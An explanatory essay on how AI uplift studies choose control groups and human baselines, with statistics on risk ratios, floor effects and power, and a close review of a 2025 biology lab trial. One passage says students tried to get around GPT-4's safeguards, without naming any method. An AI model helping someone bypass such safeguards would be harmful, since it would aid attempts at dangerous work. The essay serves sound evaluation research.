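# Choosing human baselines and control groups in studies of AI uplift

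## What an uplift study compares

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI model changes people's performance on a task. Researchers run these studies on everyday work, such as programming, and on dangerous work, where a model could help someone with little training do serious harm. Uplift is the improvement that access to the model causes, relative to a stated alternative. The alternative is usually the internet without AI. In December 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, described uplift studies as comparing people who have the model with people who use existing tools such as internet search.

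The word "uplift" is a little misleading, because some uplift studies find no improvement. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls it a misnomer for this reason. Organizations also disagree about what it means. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, found that RAND, a US research institute, counts any gain in human performance, while the British government's AI institute uses the word in reference to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and when it has, it meant a change in score from one model version to the next, which doesn't involve human performance.

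### The parts of a trial

Most uplift studies are randomized controlled trials. Researchers randomly assign participants to a treatment group, which can use the AI model being tested, or a control group, which does the same task without it. They then score each participant on an outcome, such as whether they finished, how good the work was or how long it took. The difference between the two groups' results is the estimated effect of the model.

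Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more skilled or more motivated than people who don't, in which case a simple comparison of users with non-users would include the effects of those differences in the estimated uplift. Random assignment spreads such people across both groups, so any difference between the groups' results comes from the model or from chance.

A harmless example is *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which gave tasks to 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools and assigned access to AI at random. On tasks that went beyond the apprentices' training, AI access raised productivity by 26 to 31 percentage points.

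*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used the same design in a real laboratory. Its 153 participants, nearly all novices, worked on a series of biology tasks for eight weeks. Of these, 76 had only the internet and 77 also had AI models. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the assessors did not know who had used AI, though the participants necessarily did. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

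### Two kinds of claim

An uplift study tests whether people with the model do better than people without it. Whether the model does better than people is a separate question, which researchers can test without having anyone use AI. They have the model take a test alone and compare its score with a human baseline, meaning a measured level of human performance on the same test.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, collected the numbers for both claims on the same questions. On one written biology exam, scored from 0 to 1, the results were:

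| Who took the exam | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 0.104 |
| Novices with AI models | 0.413 |
| Experts without AI | 0.310 |
| AI models alone (average) | 0.411 |

The uplift is large, since novices with AI scored about four times as high as novices without it. The models alone also beat the experts. But the last row shows that the assisted novices did almost exactly as well as the models alone, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a person and a model combine their abilities.

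The pattern did not hold on other exams. In molecular biology, models alone again outperformed experts (0.492 to 0.325), but novices with AI scored only 0.253. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, novices with AI scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211. Evidence that models outperform experts therefore does not establish that novices with AI do, or the reverse.

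Leading models were already outscoring experts on written biology tests when Hong and colleagues began their laboratory trial. Yet novices with access to such models completed no more of the core laboratory work than novices without access.

### Control groups and reference points

Members of a study's control group come from the same pool as the treatment group, do the same task and are assigned to their group at random, so researchers can attribute the difference in results to the model. A reference point is whatever people, tools or date researchers later compare the results with, to judge whether an effect is big or to compare one study with another. The control group can serve as the reference point, but it doesn't have to. Paskov and colleagues make this distinction explicitly and call the reference point a "baseline".

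The distinction matters because the two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a trial with 573 business consultants on data science tasks outside their skills. Consultants with access to ChatGPT and training in its use scored higher than the control group on all three tasks. They did not do as well as the expert data scientists who served as a benchmark. Reporting only one of these results would give a rather one-sided account of the trial.

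A comparison with a reference point is also weaker evidence about causes. The experts in the study by Zhang and colleagues had years of training that the novices lacked, and they worked under their own time limit of 15 to 30 minutes a question. The gap between them and the assisted novices therefore mixes the effect of AI with the effects of training and working conditions. Comparing the two groups of novices isolates the effect of AI access much better.

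A comparison group can also work with AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for giving an AI model extra training. Participants were randomly assigned to work with Claude Fable 5 or an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The speed-up over working without AI is presumably larger, but this design cannot measure it.

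### Statistical significance and significant uplift

In this field, "significant" can mean either statistically significant or large enough to matter, and the two are easy to confuse. A result is statistically significant if it would be unlikely to occur if the model had no effect. Even a small difference can meet that standard. If 52 percent of 10,000 people succeed with a model and 50 percent of another 10,000 succeed without it, the difference is statistically significant, but most people would consider it unimportant. If six out of ten people succeed with the model and three out of ten succeed without it, the success rate has doubled, but chance alone could easily produce that gap.

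Small trials often fail to produce a statistically significant result. The pilot reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which compared ChatGPT plus the internet with the internet alone, had too few participants to produce one.

Uplift is called significant when a developer or regulator judges the effect large enough to matter for safety. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it thought its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Statistical tests cannot settle such a claim, because someone first has to decide how much uplift is unsafe.

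OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial of 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. The researchers assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' mean score by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after the usual correction for testing many outcomes. A footnote adds that the difference would have been significant if the researchers had tested only total accuracy, so the result depended partly on how many outcomes they tested. OpenAI also said that it did not know what size of effect would be meaningful, and that standard tests mainly guard against false alarms, whereas in this field a missed danger may do far more harm.

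Kelly and colleagues recommend that researchers set a threshold for practical importance before analyzing their data, and discuss it separately from statistical significance. That seems right, and it would have helped here.

### Three kinds of validity

Researchers group the ways a comparison can mislead into a few standard types of validity problem. Construct validity is how well the tasks, groups and scores represent what they are meant to represent, such as how well a written plan represents the ability to carry it out. Internal validity is how far the difference between the groups is due to the model, and it suffers if members of the control group secretly use AI. External validity is how well the result holds for people, settings and models outside the study.

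The last of these goes out of date quickly in AI research. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts from the 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Newer models did better. The trial's results may therefore be valid for the models of mid-2025 but a poor guide to those of late 2026.

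### What a fixed task leaves open

A standard set of tasks would not by itself make uplift studies comparable. METR's pilot is a good test case because its task is harmless and about as fixed as a task can be: one script, eight hours, and a running time that anyone can measure. Someone repeating it would still have to make all of the following decisions.

| Choice | Options for the METR task | What published studies did |
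|---|---|---|
| Participants | Professional AI engineers, students, or people who have never trained a model | IT apprentices (Brosch and colleagues); experts and students as separate groups (OpenAI) |
| Tools for the control group | A text editor only, the web, or an older AI model | The web with AI models blocked (Hong and colleagues); an older model (METR) |
| Recruitment, pay and training | Volunteers or paid staff, a bonus for the fastest script or none, a lesson in using AI or none | Hourly pay with no bonus for most people on the written tasks (Zhang and colleagues); four hours of AI training for everyone (Hong and colleagues) |
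| Design | Each person in one group only, or each person with AI on one script and without it on another | One group per person (Hong and colleagues); ten people who alternated between conditions (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Human reference | The average engineer, the best engineer, or none | Average expert score (Zhang and colleagues); expert data scientists (Wiles and colleagues) |

Studies of the same model and task can reach different but correct findings, depending on who takes part and what they are compared with. In a hypothetical example, 10 percent of novices succeed at a task with the web alone, 30 percent with an older model and 40 percent with a new one. Among experts, 50 percent succeed with the web alone and 55 percent with the new model. A study of novices would find that the new model gives an uplift of 30 percentage points over the web alone, but only 10 points over the older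 model. A study of experts with a web-only control group would find an uplift of 5 points. A study comparing novices who use the new model with experts who have no AI would find the novices 10 points behind.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, advises against directly comparing existing uplift estimates, because some come from written tests and others from laboratory work. It also recommends separate uplift figures for different groups of users. Well-equipped teams may gain less in relative terms because they are already good at the work, but a modest improvement in their performance could matter more.

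### Who chooses the comparison

These choices matter because AI developers use the results of uplift studies when deciding how dangerous a new model is and what safeguards it needs. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document that accompanies the model's release, Anthropic lists uplift trials among its sources of evidence, along with automated tests, attempts by outside experts to draw out dangerous help, and third-party assessments. It also says it may skip the trials for models that do not advance the frontier.

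Such trials have been rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) surveyed seven developers and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic, with groups of eight to ten people.

The developer often picks the comparison as well. In a trial that Anthropic reported in April 2026, the company tested biologists with PhDs and compared them with an internet-only control group of six. It also set its own threshold for a notable result, which was an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures, out of a possible 18, in the plans that people wrote with the model's help. Participants with the new model did significantly better than the control group, according to the company, but they averaged 4.3 failures, well above the threshold. Outsiders can see both comparisons here, but Paskov and colleagues report that published uplift studies often leave out key details of their methods for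 safety reasons, and some studies are never made public.

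## How the control group's success rate shapes the result

Many uplift studies count how many people complete a task with the model and how many complete it without. Researchers usually combine the two success rates into a single number for the effect. They can do this in several ways, which can give very different impressions of the same data when the control group almost always fails or often succeeds.

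### Ratios, differences and odds

Call the success rate with the model T, for treatment, and the success rate without it C, for control. The usual measures are:

- risk ratio = T / C
- risk difference = T − C
- odds ratio = [T / (1 − T)] / [C / (1 − C)]

The terms "risk ratio" and "risk difference" come from medicine, where the outcome is often something bad, such as a heart attack. In an uplift study, the "risk" is the chance of succeeding. A risk ratio of 2 means that people with the model succeed twice as often as people without it, and a risk difference of 10 percentage points means that ten more people in every hundred succeed with the model. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 20 percent gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The odds ratio is the odds with the model divided by the odds without it.

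Suppose 30 percent of people with a model succeed at some task. The measured effect then depends entirely on the control group:

| Control group's success rate | Risk ratio | Risk difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15 | 28 points | 21 |
| 10% | 3 | 20 points | 3.9 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 10 points | 1.7 |
| 30% | 1 | 0 points | 1 |

People with the model have the same success rate in every row of the table, but the risk ratio falls from 15 to 1. Researchers can change the control group's success rate without changing the model, for instance by recruiting more skilled people, allowing better tools or giving everyone more time. Those changes would normally help the people with the model too, so the table is a simplification, but there is no reason to expect both rates to rise by the same proportion.

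The risk ratio also cannot exceed 1 / C, where C is the control group's success rate, because no group's success rate can exceed 100 percent. The highest possible ratio is 50 if 2 percent of the control group succeed, and 2 if half of them do.

A ratio is hard to use as a safety threshold because the control group's success rate limits how high the ratio can go. Suppose a developer decides that a fivefold increase in success would be dangerous. If 20 percent of the control group succeed, everyone with the model would have to succeed to reach the threshold. If 25 percent succeed, the ratio cannot go above 4, so no model could count as dangerous, however capable. A developer could therefore pass the test, perhaps without meaning to, by choosing a fairly easy task or a fairly skilled control group.

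Risk differences can make an important effect look small when the control group's success rate is very low. If a model raises the success rate from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, the difference is only 0.9 percentage points, but the rate has gone up tenfold. If a thousand people try, about ten will succeed instead of one, which is a large increase for a task that could kill many people.

Whether to use the risk difference or the ratio depends on the question. To estimate how many more people would succeed, one multiplies the risk difference by the number of people who try. The ratio is more useful when the real-world success rate is unknown, perhaps because attackers have worse equipment than the study's participants. Using it then requires assuming that the model would multiply the attackers' chances by the same factor, which a trial cannot show. The easiest solution is to publish both groups'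 success rates, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

Odds ratios have no upper limit. Statisticians like them because they work well in models that adjust for differences between people or tasks, but readers tend to mistake them for risk ratios. The two are close when success is rare but not when it is common. An odds ratio of 3 could describe a rise from 5 percent to about 14 percent, which is a risk ratio of 2.7, or a rise from 50 percent to 75 percent, which is a risk ratio of 1.5.

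### A published example

Zhang and colleagues summarize their study by reporting that novices with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to a little over 17 percent, which is a risk ratio of about 3.4 and a risk difference of about 12 percentage points. Describing the odds ratio as "times more accurate" exaggerates the result somewhat but doesn't undermine the conclusion, because the effect is large on any of these measures. The figure can also obscure the fact that 17 percent accuracy is still poor.

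The same study shows how the choice of measure can change which result looks most worrying. These are the average scores on three of its tests, as percentages:

| Test | Internet only | With AI models | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology exam | 5.1 | 27.7 | 5.4 | 22.6 points |
| Human pathogen exam | 10.4 | 41.3 | 4.0 | 30.9 points |
| Coding task | 16.7 | 77.8 | 4.7 | 61.1 points |

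The virology exam has the largest ratio but the smallest difference. The ratio is high mainly because the control group scored so badly. On the coding task, people usually failed without AI and usually succeeded with it, which seems to me a bigger change in what they could do, despite the lower ratio.

### Floor and ceiling effects

A floor effect occurs when nearly everyone fails, and a ceiling effect when nearly everyone succeeds. Either way, the results contain little information about whether the model helps.

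When the control group's success rate is near zero, the risk ratio is also very unstable. If 15 of 50 people succeed with the model and 1 of 50 succeeds without it, the ratio is 15. If one more person in the control group had happened to succeed, the ratio would be 7.5. If nobody in the control group had succeeded, it would be undefined. Across these three cases, the risk difference ranges only from 26 to 30 percentage points.

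When most of the control group succeeds, the success rate has little room to rise. If 90 percent of the control group and 99 percent of people with the model succeed, the risk ratio is 1.1. But the failure rate has fallen from 10 percent to 1 percent, so someone comparing failure rates could report a tenfold improvement from the same data.

Researchers can avoid both problems by choosing a task that only some of the control group can do, or by giving partial credit. To choose well, they have to predict how people will perform before the study starts, which is hard. The largest laboratory trial to date illustrates this difficulty.

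### The 2025 laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 participants in the Boston area, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant laboratory methods. About four in five were undergraduates. The study included 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and participants received hourly pay and a bonus for completing it.

Participants worked alone on five tasks: a warm-up in measuring liquids, cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), producing a harmless virus, and quantifying RNA. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and let them try as often as they liked. The main outcome was success at the core sequence of cell culture, cloning and virus production.

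Both groups could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific databases. They could read online forums but not post in them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging apps so that nobody could ask an expert for help. The researchers also blocked the internet group's access to AI models, including the AI summaries in search engines. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally stop dangerous requests, and it received new models as the companies released them.

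All participants took a four-hour course on using AI before they were randomly assigned to groups. If only the AI group had taken the course, the gap between the groups would have combined the effect of the models with the effect of the training.

Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core sequence. The results for the separate tasks look rather different:

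| Task | Internet group | AI group | Risk ratio | Risk difference | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 | 4.2 points | 1.3 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 13.6 points | 1.8 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 | −2.8 points | 5.4 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 | 6.3 points | 8.4 |
| RNA quantification | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 | 3.8 points | 15.2 |
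| Core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1.4 points | 15.2 |

RNA quantification has the highest risk ratio, but that ratio is based on only eight successes in the AI group and five in the control group. Cell culture has a much lower ratio, based on 53 successes in the AI group and 42 in the control group, and was the only task where the gap came close to statistical significance. Its ratio could not have reached 2 even if everyone in the AI group had succeeded, because more than half of the control group succeeded.

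### Planned and observed success rates

Before a trial, researchers calculate how many participants they need, usually to reach a certain statistical power. Power is the probability of a statistically significant result if the model has an effect of a given size. It depends on the number of participants, the size of the effect, and the control group's success rate.

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the core sequence. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting that gap, they needed about 75 people in each group, and they got them. The trouble was with the success rates:

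| Task | Internet group, planned | Internet group, observed | AI group, planned | AI group, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55.3% | 58% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18.4% | 85.5% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 42% | 11.8% | 63% | 18.2% |
| Core sequence | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

In their plan, the researchers predicted the internet group's success rate at cell culture almost correctly and underestimated how much AI would help there. Their prediction for the internet group was badly wrong for cloning, where they had expected AI to help most. They attribute the low success rates to the tasks being much harder for novices than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested.

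With so few successes, the trial had little statistical power. The researchers calculated afterwards that, given the internet group's actual success rate, they had about a 36 percent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 (about 12 percent of the AI group completing the core sequence) and a 73 percent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3 (about 17 percent). So if AI had nearly doubled the completion rate, the trial would probably have missed it.

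With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed at least 13 for a significant result on the test the researchers used, a risk ratio of about 2.6. Detecting a smaller effect would take a much larger trial. Detecting a doubling with 90 percent power takes roughly 95 people per group when the control group's success rate is 18.8 percent, but about 350 when it is 6.6 percent.

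Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

The same few people also tended to succeed at all three core tasks. If success at one task had been unrelated to success at the others, about 1 percent of the internet group would have completed all three, but 6.6 percent did. The main result therefore depended a good deal on which group a handful of very capable novices happened to be assigned to.

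### What forecasters expected

The researchers were not the only people to get the success rates wrong. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report a survey of 77 people who predicted the results before they came out. Thirty were superforecasters, meaning people with a record of accurate predictions, 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists. Their median forecasts for the core sequence were:

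| | Internet group | AI group | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 | 15 points |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | 8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 | −1.4 points |

Virologists did worst, mostly because they thought that novices would be far better at laboratory work than they were. But who expected the most from AI? Measured by ratios, the virologists expected less from it than the superforecasters did. Measured by differences, they expected slightly more. (These are ratios and differences between median forecasts, so they are only a rough guide to what individuals thought, and the groups were small.)

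The survey also covered the risk of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least a trillion dollars of damage. The median estimate was 0.3 percent before the results and 0.2 percent afterwards. Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them.

Parry and colleagues then asked about a hypothetical future trial in which 25 percent of the AI group and 5 percent of the internet group completed the core sequence. Given this fivefold uplift, the forecasters' median risk estimate rose to 0.7 percent. It rose to 1.3 percent when they imagined a success rate of 50 percent. They seem to have been responding to how many novices could do the work, which a ratio alone does not show. A rise from 1 percent to 5 percent is also fivefold, but I doubt it would have raised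 their estimate as much.

### Whom to count, and which way to test

The main analysis included the 25 of 153 participants who dropped out or missed too many sessions. In that analysis, 68.8 percent of the AI group and 55.3 percent of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, with a P value of 0.059. The P value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the model had no effect. A result is usually called statistically significant if its P value is below 0.05.

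Hong and colleagues also ran an analysis limited to the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finished all the tasks early. Among them, 51 of 64 people with AI succeeded at cell culture (79.7 percent), compared with 40 of 64 without it (62.5 percent). The P value fell to 0.025, so the difference was statistically significant.

The second analysis left out 13 people from the AI group and 12 from the internet group. Only two of the people left out of each group had succeeded at cell culture, so removing them raised both success rates. It also widened the gap between the groups from 13.6 to 17.2 percentage points.

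Both analyses are legitimate. Counting everyone measures the effect of offering people access to AI, and it keeps the groups as they were randomly assigned. Counting only those who attended gives a better idea of what AI does for people who persist, who are arguably more like a determined attacker. But AI itself may affect who stays. If it kept weaker participants from giving up, for example, the people remaining in the two groups would not be comparable. This is probably not a serious problem here, since almost equal numbers left each group, but the researchers were right to make the full count their main analysis.

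The P value of 0.025 should also be treated with caution because the researchers tested several tasks separately and did not correct for multiple comparisons. They reasoned that each task involved a distinct skill. A standard correction for the four tasks after the warm-up would have required a P value below 0.0125.

The tests were also one-sided, meaning they could detect only a benefit from AI. A two-sided test, which could also detect that AI made people worse, would have roughly doubled the P values, to about 0.12 for everyone and 0.05 for those who attended. Hong and colleagues registered the one-sided test in advance and explain that their hypothesis had a direction.

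Testing only for improvement is defensible when the worry is that AI makes novices more dangerous. But it builds in the expectation that AI will help, which Kelly and colleagues warn can bias how researchers design and analyze their studies. The P value of 0.759 for the core sequence means only that there was no evidence of a benefit, and it cannot show whether AI held people back.

### Partial progress and the pooled estimate

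Because so few people completed the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also measured how far each person got. They divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed each step except the last one in cloning, or 21 of the 22. Active Site gives the figure as 16 out of 17, apparently because it counted only the three core tasks. People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, a statistically significant difference.

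The 21 steps are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has completed the first four, so an early lead carries over into later steps. A separate analysis for each task, which avoids counting that lead several times, put the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task. This is decent evidence of some benefit, but it is less clear how much the benefit matters, since a person who gets most of the way through a laboratory procedure still has no finished product.

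After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers also built a statistical model that pooled the results of all five tasks and allowed for differences in people's ability. In this model, AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by an estimated 1.42. The 95 percent credible interval, which has a 95 percent probability of containing the true value if the model's assumptions are right, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of any benefit was about 86 percent. For the core sequence alone, the estimated multiplier was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

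Pooling makes good use of scarce data, but "a typical task" is hard to define when the control group's success rate varies so much. The risk ratio could not have exceeded 1.3 on the warm-up, while it could have reached 15 on RNA quantification. The same models and people could produce a different average ratio on easier or harder tasks, so I would trust the direction of the pooled estimate more than its size.

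### How to read the trial

These results could mean that AI gave novices no substantial uplift, that it gave them a modest one, or that the trial was too weak to show which is true.

Hong and colleagues combine the first two. They conclude that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase the number of novices who completed complex procedures, but were associated with a modest benefit. The core sequence supports the first claim, and the evidence on cell culture, intermediate steps and pooled success rates supports the second. Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that the low success rates limit what anyone can learn from the main outcome.

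How much a reader can learn from the trial depends on the measure used. The 95 percent confidence interval for the risk ratio, which is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could have cut the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubled it, and a reader who sees only this interval will conclude that the trial was uninformative.

The interval for the risk difference runs from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9, which rules out the 21.6-point gain the researchers had planned for. But the same planned effect expressed as a risk ratio is about 2.1, which is well inside the interval for the ratio, so the results don't rule it out on that scale.

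For this reason I think "uninformative" is too harsh. The trial gives good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not enable a large share of novices to do this work within eight weeks, but poor evidence about whether the models doubled a small chance of success, which might matter more to someone worried about rare but catastrophic attacks.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, argues in an essay published by METR that the trial was very informative. His first reason is that the result surprised most of the forecasters and led some to lower their estimates of the risk. His second is that the trial established how well novices do at this work, which experts had disagreed about. Knowing this will help people interpret the gains found in later trials. A gain of 15 percentage points, for example, would more than triple the internet group's success rate of 6.6 percent.

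Righetti points out that the trial measured the models together with people's ability to use them, and some people used them poorly. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although pictures of a failing experiment might have helped the models diagnose it. Righetti therefore thinks such trials may underestimate what AI could do outside the laboratory, where users have more time to learn and other companies can build tools on top of the models. Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who uploaded more images did better at cell culture, so it is hard to know how much the lack of images mattered.

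The models' mistakes are another reason for caution. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials for cloning, and only 12 of them (21 percent) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues went through the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked, which raises the success rate to 41 percent. Those 29 may have been the more capable participants, so others might not have done as well with better advice. Still, the higher rate suggests that part of the floor effect came from bad advice rather than poor lab skills, so a repeat of the trial with newer models could find more uplift.

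The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, during which companies released four new frontier models. Righetti sees finding skilled staff as a bigger obstacle to repeating it than money, and proposes running trials about every six months alongside the faster tests that developers use for each release. He also calls for work to begin on trials with experts, which are harder to run, and for developers to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed.

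The size of a repeat trial matters as much as its timing. Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues after seeing the results expected 7 percent of an AI group to complete the core sequence in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. If they are right about 2030 and the internet group's success rate stays at 6.6 percent, a trial would need about 700 people in each group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference.

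## Testing novices, students or experts

Participants' existing skills strongly affect both their success rates in a trial and how much a model helps them. Novices have the most to gain, but may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Experts can ask good questions and check the answers, but may not need much help. Which group benefits more depends on the task and on how reliable the model is.

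### How prior skill changes uplift

Suppose a task has ten steps, and getting any of them wrong ruins the result. A novice knows none of the steps, a partly trained person knows five and an expert knows nine. For each step they don't know, all three have a 70 percent chance of finding the right answer on the web. A model gives the right answer either 80 or 90 percent of the time. When the model is wrong, the novice never notices, the partly trained person fixes half of the errors, and the expert fixes four in five.

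Each person's chance of finishing is the chance of getting one unknown step right, raised to the power of the number of unknown steps. A novice using the weaker model has ten unknown steps and gets each one right 80 percent of the time, so the chance of finishing is 0.8^10, or 11 percent. The partly trained person has five unknown steps and gets each one right 90 percent of the time (80 percent from the model, plus half of the remaining 20), so the chance is 0.9^5, or 59 percent.

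| | Web only | Model right 80% of the time | Model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 3% | 11% | 35% |
| Partly trained person | 17% | 59% | 77% |
| Expert | 70% | 96% | 98% |

With the weaker model, the novice gains 8 percentage points, the partly trained person 42 and the expert 26. With the stronger model, the gains are 32, 61 and 28 points. The partly trained person gains most from either model, because this person has gaps to fill and can also spot mistakes. Raising reliability from 80 to 90 percent quadruples the novice's uplift but hardly changes the expert's. Measured by risk ratios, though, the novice gains most from either model.

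These numbers are invented, but testers have reported both effects behind them. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that users who knew how to challenge its Mythos 5.1 model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. The errors included quantities wrong by a factor of ten and figures that turned out to be guesses. Some of Anthropic's science fellows also tested the model and found that they needed their subject knowledge to phrase questions that got useful answers.

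Anthropic reported in April 2026 that several experts who tested the model Mythos Preview independently concluded that it helped most where the user knew least. One of them cautioned that people may just be bad at recognizing errors outside their own field. If so, users' ratings of how much a model helped them are least reliable in the fields they know least, which is also where those ratings are highest.

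Hong and colleagues suggest that differences in expertise may explain why their novices gained so little in the laboratory when other researchers have reported that AI speeds up trained scientists' work. They point out that experts write the questions in biology benchmarks, using technical terms. A high score therefore shows how well a model answers someone who already knows how to ask. In their trial, participants who used AI more did not do better, but this is hard to interpret because people who are stuck probably ask more questions.

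### Who counts as a novice

Researchers use "novice" for people with quite different backgrounds. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, had 527 participants write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. It sets the most detailed limits on who counts as a novice, with a minimum and a maximum qualification for each field.

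| Source | Who qualifies |
|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | People with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant laboratory methods |
| OpenAI, student group | People with at least one university-level biology course |
| Gupta and colleagues, biology | People who have completed at least one college-level course in a relevant life science, but not a major or minor in biology |
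| Gupta and colleagues, nuclear | People who have completed no more than two courses in nuclear science |
| Anthropic, safety threshold for known weapons | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree |

The chemical and radiological limits follow the same pattern as the biological ones. In the nuclear field, Gupta and colleagues set no minimum, because introductory physics teaches little about weapons and university courses don't cover the main danger in their scenario, which is smuggling stolen material.

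A history student who has never taken a biology course would meet the laboratory trial's limit on experience, but would have too little training for the other two biology studies. A biology graduate would fit Anthropic's description of the people it worries about, but would be overqualified for the biology part of the Amazon study. Anthropic and Amazon could therefore test the same model on the same task and get different results because they chose different kinds of non-experts.

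Studies define "expert" no more consistently. OpenAI's experts had a PhD and professional laboratory experience. In the Amazon study, experts only graded the plans, and technical graders needed a finished or nearly finished PhD in the field, knowledge of such weapons or, for radiological and nuclear plans, decades of technical work at reactors. In April 2026 Anthropic described a trial in which the "human experts" were biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or defense. Two months later, it called a chemistry test a "non-expert PhD exercise".

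Gupta and colleagues give two reasons for excluding people with no training. Such people could not carry out a model's instructions, and even with a very capable model they would face too many other obstacles to plausibly succeed. Both reasons are predictions about what a trial would find. They are plausible for work with physical materials, but less so for a study of written plans. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices using AI outscored experts on three of the four exams that had expert scores.

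People with more training are excluded for different reasons. Gupta and colleagues argue that such people could already plan an attack without a model, so including them would mix existing skill with uplift and inflate the measured effect. But if the groups are balanced, existing skill raises scores both with and without the model, and cancels out when researchers subtract one average from the other. Skilled participants are more likely to make uplift look too small, because they have less room to improve. The better reason, based on policy, is that most safety frameworks focus on whether a model newly enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat, which rules out experts.

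### OpenAI's 2024 study of experts and students

OpenAI's January 2024 trial is still unusual because it tested people with two levels of training. The researchers randomized the 50 biologists and the 50 students separately. Everyone had up to five hours for five written research tasks. Graders scored the answers on ten-point scales without knowing which came from people with access to GPT-4. That model is long out of date, so the trial is now useful mainly for its design.

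| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Gain in completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Version of GPT-4 | Research version that did not refuse dangerous questions | Standard version |
| Conversations with a refusal or technical error | About 1% | About 10% |
| Used AI models daily before the study | Very few | About half |

The experts gained more than three times as much in accuracy as the students, but they also had a better tool, so the result doesn't show that experts benefit more from AI. OpenAI gave the experts an unrestricted version of the model, partly to make up for their lack of practice with AI, while the students spent a good deal of time trying to get around the standard model's safeguards. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of training in biology, experience with AI and the version of the model.

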